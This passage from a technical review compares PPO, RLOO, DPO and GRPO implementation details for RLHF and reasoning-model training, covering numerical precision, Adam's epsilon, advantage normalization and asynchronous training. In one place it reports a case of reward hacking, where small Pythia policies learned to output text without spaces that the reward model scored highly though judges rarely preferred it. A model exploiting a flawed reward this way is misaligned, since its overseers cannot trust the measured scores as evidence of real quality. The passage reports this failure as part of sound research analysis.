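RLOO, the simpler method, also had an implementation detail that could go wrong. Programs often store numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format that saves memory but rounds heavily. The probabilities a model computes while generating an answer then differ slightly from those it computes during training, so their ratio is no longer exactly 1. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so these errors can build up. Hugging Face found that clipping discarded about 3% of each batch in PPO but 20–40% in RLOO. Taking more gradient steps barely changed RLOO's figure, which suggests that it was caused by numerical error rather than by the policy moving too far.

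However, the announcement's example exaggerates the problem. Its ratio of 12.19 for one short answer comes from summing log probabilities over ten tokens on one side and nine on the other. Over the same nine tokens, the ratio is about 0.98, and clipping would not change it. The example therefore can't explain the measured 20–40%, though that figure may still be right.

### Was the PPO baseline weak?

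Hugging Face's results seem to contradict those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who put PPO well behind RLOO. Hugging Face described RLOO as competitive with PPO. According to its documentation, RLOO had a win rate of 53.2% on TL;DR with Pythia at 1 billion parameters, and *PPOv2 Trainer* gives 52.8% for PPO. GPT-3.5 was the judge in both tests. Both runs used the same reward model and started from the same fine-tuned model, which scored 34.4%. The 0.4-point difference between RLOO and PPO is well within chance.

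The two tests differ in several ways:

- **Model size.** Hugging Face's comparison used a model about a seventh the size. Other jobs on its machines interrupted the 6.9-billion-parameter runs, and the documentation lists them as still to be done.
- **Judge.** The fine-tuned model that scored 34.4% with GPT-3.5 scored 21.3% with GPT-4, so win rates from the two judges are not comparable.
- **Settings.** Hugging Face gave RLOO larger batches than PPO and set its KL penalty to 0.03, while PPO kept the default.
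- **Task.** Hugging Face tested summaries only. The 32-point gap in the paper comes from HH with Llama.

On TL;DR, Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO scored 6.6 points below RLOO with two answers per prompt. Hugging Face later trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the same RLOO method, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries 78.7% of the time, 4.5 points higher than Ahmadian and colleagues' result at the same size. If two implementations of RLOO can differ by that much, PPO's 6.6-point shortfall could easily be due to its settings. But this shows only that the PPO baseline may have been weak. Neither comparison included a better-tuned PPO run at 6.9 billion parameters that closed the gap.

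Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO (0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.00002) and only the first two for PPO, but the extra option gave RLOO no advantage because every method ended up with 0.000001. A bigger concern is that the learning rate is the only setting they report searching for PPO, which also has λ, a clipping range and a critic to tune. Their training details include neither the λ used for PPO's win rates nor what the critic was initialized from, the kind of choice that Huang's lists record.

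The evidence is stronger for HH with Llama. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 60.6 for RLOO with four answers and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and a 16-token reply can seldom help much. The reward model can't be the cause, because every reinforcement learning method used the same one and the others reached higher rewards.

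The paper's ablation also suggests that the PPO baseline was poor. With λ at 1, removing clipping and the ratio made little difference on the same model and dataset. A PPO run with λ = 1 should therefore have had a win rate close to the 52.3% of vanilla policy gradient, not 32.0%. This is an inference, because the ablation measured reward instead of win rate, but it is hard to explain the results otherwise. A better choice of λ would probably have raised PPO's win rate by about 20 points. PPO would still have trailed RLOO by around 10 points, so the case for RLOO on this dataset still holds.

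### PPO against DPO

DPO goes further than RLOO and gives up both the reward model and sampling during training. It trains the policy directly on pairs of answers:

$$-\log \sigma\left(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)\right)$$

The formula is the reward model's loss with a different score, $s(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. This score is called DPO's implicit reward, and it allows a direct comparison with an ordinary reward model.

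Huang and his co-authors made that comparison in their 2024 paper. At all three model sizes, DPO's implicit reward agreed with human preferences on validation data less often than the separate reward model did. One possible reason is that the implicit reward sums contributions from every token, while a reward model can produce a single score at the EOS token. Because the comparison tested how well DPO models rank summaries, it doesn't establish that they write worse ones.

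In the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO trailed PPO by 1 point on TL;DR but beat it on HH by 9.8 points with Pythia and 29.9 with Llama. The problem with the PPO baseline also affects the Llama result, which compares the method that wrote the longest answers with the one that wrote the shortest.

Two other papers from 2024 supported PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues pointed out that DPO's loss constrains the policy only on answers in the preference data, so a policy can satisfy it and still give high probability to answers nobody has rated. PPO samples from the policy during training, so the reward model can score such answers. In their experiments, PPO beat the alternatives on every task, from dialogue to programming. On a set of programming competition problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4%, against 16.4% for AlphaCode, an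 earlier system with 41 billion parameters. Both systems could submit ten programs per problem, chosen from a thousand.

Xu and colleagues attributed PPO's success to normalizing advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. Huang also lists advantage normalization, but it was already in OpenAI's code, so the overlap is not evidence that Xu and colleagues used his work. It does support his general point that PPO's reputation depends on how people implement it.

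Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for PPO, which beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. This gives a team with limited time a reason to work on its data before taking on PPO.

These results are compatible with RLOO's. PPO and RLOO both learn from answers the current policy has just generated, while DPO does not. Any advantage PPO has over DPO may come from that fresh data, in which case it is weak evidence that PPO needs its critic.

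### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 no single method had replaced PPO. Hugging Face describes a field that moved from PPO to DPO and related methods, and then to methods such as GRPO, which brought back sampling but often replaced the learned reward model with automatic checks. Of the nine training libraries Hugging Face compared in March 2026, six offered PPO, six offered GRPO or a similar method, five offered DPO, and three offered RLOO. These counts show what developers can run, but a library may keep a method long after most people have stopped using it.

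RLOO's place among TRL's main trainers is also an uncertain sign of popularity, because maintaining it alongside GRPO takes little extra work. Large parts of the two programs are the same almost line for line. The formulas differ mainly in the KL penalty, which RLOO subtracts from the reward and GRPO puts in the loss as a separate term. Shirin Yamani has since refactored Huang's RLOO trainer. By default it now makes one update per batch, so the probability ratio stays at 1 and the clipping inherited from PPO has no effect.

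## Whether the findings hold for larger models and newer training

Huang's write-ups compare model sizes twice, with three sizes of Pythia in the 2024 paper and two sizes of GPT-2 in the 2023 write-up. All five models are small by current standards. They also generated short texts, whereas much reinforcement learning since 2025 has trained models to reason through long problems.

### Three sizes of Pythia

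Huang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each. They used the same learning rate for every model size and training stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good value at each stage.

Results improved with model size. On validation data, the reward models agreed with human choices 62.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. The reward models did about as well on summaries of news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries.

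The two 1-billion-parameter runs that ended up producing text without spaces had moved very far from the fine-tuned model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At the paper's penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty lowered their reward by roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points. Their total reward was still higher than in the other runs, even though the judge rarely preferred their summaries. PPO had maximized the reward, so the problem was that the reward model gave high scores to text without spaces.

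The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The larger ones agreed on 72.6% and 76.7%. Since GPT-3.5 also judged the summaries, some of the improvement with size may come from the larger reward models' closer agreement with the judge.

The experiment covers only one task, with short summaries. Using a single learning rate makes the experiment easy to repeat, but that rate may suit one model size better than another. Apart from reward whitening, Huang and his co-authors did not test the effect of removing individual details. They showed that the whole recipe works at three model sizes, but not which details matter more as models grow.

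### Adam's epsilon

The 2023 write-up does have evidence of this kind for one detail. The Adam optimizer divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of how large its gradients have recently been. It adds epsilon to the denominator so that it never divides by a number close to zero. Both running averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them. PyTorch and TensorFlow make this correction at different points:

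$$\Delta\theta_{\text{PyTorch}} = -\alpha\,\hat{m}_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{TensorFlow}} = -\alpha\,\hat{m}_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $t$ the number of updates so far, $\hat{m}_t$ the corrected average gradient and $v_t$ the running average of squared gradients. The constant $\beta_2$, usually 0.999, sets how slowly older values lose weight in that average. On the first update, $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is about 0.03, so the epsilon term in PyTorch is about a thirtieth of the one in TensorFlow. After a few thousand updates the two are almost equal.

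The difference matters most for weights with small gradients. With epsilon at 0.00001, as in OpenAI's code, a weight whose first gradient is 0.001 moves by 99% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 76% in TensorFlow. If the first gradient is 0.00001, the weight moves by 50% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 3% in TensorFlow.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect by training with both versions of Adam on the data they had recorded from OpenAI's program. After two epochs, the policies compared as follows:

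| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten in TensorFlow's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL divergence was about 6 times as large as with OpenAI's code, and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. Rewriting the optimizer brought every figure close to OpenAI's, which is good evidence that the optimizer caused the difference.

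With GPT-2, the two optimizers performed about the same. With GPT-2 XL, which is about 12 times larger, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one seed. So a detail that hardly matters in a small model can make training a larger one less stable. Huang and his co-authors did not explain why. Smaller gradients in the larger model would account for it, but they did not test this. It is also unclear how general the finding is, because the 25 details in the 2024 paper do not include the optimizer correction, even though the largest model there has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

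Epsilon still needs attention, but OpenAI's value is no longer a safe default. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) moved epsilon in the opposite direction, to $10^{-15}$, ten billion times smaller than OpenAI's value, so that it would not outweigh small gradients. At that value the two versions of Adam are practically the same, and even weights with tiny gradients take large early steps.

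### GRPO and checkable answers

Reasoning models changed the training setup more than model size did. Developers now often train on problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a final mathematics answer with the correct one or by running tests on the model's code. Khatri and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Checking answers with a program removes the reward model and its learned errors, but a model can still reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. For that reason, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, removed many true-or-false questions from their training data.

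The best-known algorithm for this setting is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ the number of answers. Like RLOO, GRPO needs no value model, but it divides by the standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipped objective.

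Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Some of Huang's details have no place in this setup, while others carry over:

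| Detail in the write-ups | With GRPO and checkable answers |
|---|---|
| λ, the value model's starting point, clipping of its loss | Gone with the value model |
| Reading the reward at the EOS token, normalizing the reward model's scores | Gone with the reward model |
| KL penalty in the reward | Moved to the loss, or left out |
| Score of −1 for unfinished answers | Replaced by other rules for answers that reach the length limit |
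| Whitening of advantages | Kept, in several versions |
| Clipping of the probability ratio | Kept, often with a higher upper limit |
| Separate padding and EOS tokens, no dropout, Adam's epsilon | Still relevant |

Some newer methods still use value models. Khatri and colleagues describe VAPO, a version of PPO for long reasoning that trains the value model before the policy. VAPO outperformed GRPO in its developers' tests and has since been used to train large models. Huang's details about the value model still apply to such systems.

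Some developers now use a rule close to the one for unfinished answers, leaving answers that reach the length limit out of training. Otherwise, the checker would find no correct answer and mark them wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Liu and colleagues found that this helped substantially with a limit of about 8,000 tokens but much less with 20,000, where many of the unfinished answers were repeating themselves. Without this filtering, a growing share of a tuned model's overlong answers repeated themselves and never stopped. Huang had warned of a similar failure to stop, though it was caused by using the same token for padding and EOS.

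### Studies of reasoning models

Liu and colleagues ran ablations on reasoning models like those Engstrom and Andrychowicz had run on simulated robots. The study is directly tied to the write-ups because Huang and Weixun Wang both co-wrote it. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and tested one technique at a time on six benchmarks.

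The effect of most techniques depended on the model or the data. For example, DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. With the limit at 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to only about 1.2%, so rare tokens gain little. The tokens clipped most often at that limit included "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. The higher limit helped instruction-tuned models, but it had little effect on models that had only been pretrained, or harmed them.

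The best upper limit also changed with size, from 0.32, the highest value tested, for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.28 for the larger one. This suggests that settings tuned on one model may not suit another, but only two models were compared, and the bands around the curves show fluctuation within a run rather than variation between seeds.

The method of averaging the loss also mattered. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. DAPO gives every token equal weight. Liu and colleagues found that equal weighting worked better for pretrained models and GRPO's method worked better for tuned ones. They then combined equal weighting with a second change, in which they subtracted the group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With PPO's ordinary loss, this combination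 beat both GRPO and DAPO.

Khatri and colleagues used far more computation, over 400,000 GPU-hours, and asked whether a choice raises the best result a model can reach or only gets it there sooner. They fitted each run's success rate on unseen problems, $R$, to a curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the computation spent so far, and $R_0$ is the starting success rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $B$ sets how steeply it rises, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which half the gain has been reached. Repeating one run three times showed that differences in $A$ of less than about 0.02 could be noise.

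"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" tested choices on an 8-billion-parameter model, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then reverted them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these changes hardly affected the performance at which training levels off and mainly made training less efficient. Three ways of normalizing advantages performed about equally well, which fits what Andrychowicz and colleagues had found for robots. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

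These results suggest that many details matter less than Huang's lists might imply, at least for the final score. They also show that judging details from short runs is risky. Small batches looked better early on, but larger ones overtook them and levelled off at a higher score. The baseline recipe became unstable only after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once the program was cutting off more than 10% of answers for length.

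### Different probabilities from the same weights

A tiny numerical difference had one of the largest effects in the study. Developers normally use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. The two programs round differently, so the probability ratio can differ from 1 before any update, as it did in Hugging Face's RLOO runs.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had traced the largest differences to the model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. To reduce them, it computed that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues added this to their baseline, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin for noise.

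The size of the gain depended on the rest of the recipe. Within ScaleRL, returning to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it hurt Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters per token. Khatri and colleagues therefore advise keeping a safeguard even when it seems redundant at one model size.

Huang and his co-authors had already found milder mismatches. In their 2024 work, padding a prompt on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's score by about 0.0005 on average, which they considered negligible. The 2023 write-up describes a more serious one. OpenAI's code divides the model's token scores by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, before computing the probabilities for training. When Huang and his co-authors skipped this step in an informal test, the KL divergence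 rose too fast and performance fell.

The ratio check from the 2022 post can miss such an error. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training code before the first update, so the old and new probabilities match and the ratio is 1 even if the text came from a different distribution. If the old probabilities come from the program that generated the text, the check reveals the mismatch, but a small deviation from 1 no longer necessarily indicates a bug.

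### Asynchronous training

In the 2022 post on the ICLR Blog Track, Huang and his co-authors doubted that asynchronous PPO was better than ordinary PPO. An asynchronous system keeps collecting experience while the policy trains, so its processors spend less time idle, but the policy learns from experience collected by an older version of itself. They found too few benchmarks to show that the reduced idle time made up for the older experience, and recommended faster environments instead. With a faster version of the Atari games, their PPO ran three times as fast and learned as much from each step.

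That advice doesn't carry over well to language models, where the slow part is usually the policy writing its own answers. An ordinary system must wait for the longest answer in each batch. Huang and two of his co-authors on the summarization paper took up the asynchronous approach themselves in *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They separated generation from training so that both could run at once, and reported faster training. In an earlier version, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, they tested how well training tolerated answers from an older version of the policy. Of the methods they compared, online DPO, which applies DPO's loss to answers generated during training, tolerated them best.

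This is compatible with the 2022 post, which called the evidence insufficient and dealt with games and robots. It also gave Huang a second line of influence, separate from his lists of details. Khatri and colleagues cite *Asynchronous RLHF* for their basic setup, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar system. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and *COPC* (2026), a paper on correcting for stale data, also cite *Asynchronous RLHF*.

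One common correction multiplies each token's contribution by the probability ratio, up to a maximum. *LlamaRL* (2025) uses this approach for large-scale training and argues that PPO's clipping was designed for a subtly different problem. PPO ignores a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction the update favors, while a capped weight only limits the token's influence. Khatri and colleagues found that adding a loss of this type, called CISPO, to their baseline gave a higher performance ceiling than adding DAPO's clipped loss. In their full recipe the two ceilings were similar, though CISPO was more efficient and less sensitive to its settings.

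How much staleness training can tolerate depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), again including Weixun Wang, showed this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters using GRPO without correcting for stale data, and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Doubling that number roughly halved the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable.

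Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time until collapse. Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supported this result. A run whose reward is rising steadily may therefore still collapse later. The results also help explain why no single limit on staleness has emerged. In *Soft Policy Optimization*, training was stable when the generating model was refreshed every one to four steps. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the training program get up to eight steps ahead, but their learning rate was a sixth of the one in Huang's 2024 paper.

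Some researchers now treat stale data as normal. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for such data matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. If that result holds more widely, the first-minibatch ratio check will matter less, because the method doesn't require the two policies to be the same.

### What laboratories disclose

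Almost all of this evidence comes from published experiments, but the companies with the strongest models publish little about their training code. Khatri and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI had released no details of how it trained its o1 reasoning models. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 much more fully. The developers of Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and MiniMax-01 also published parts of their recipes, but without extensive experiments to justify their choices.

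Anyone can look up how open projects such as Tülu 3 handle padding or compute a ratio in their code. For a closed model, an outsider cannot tell whether the developers followed Huang's lists, inherited the same choices from OpenAI's early code or worked them out themselves. If the developers don't mention the write-ups, that is not evidence that they either used or ignored them.
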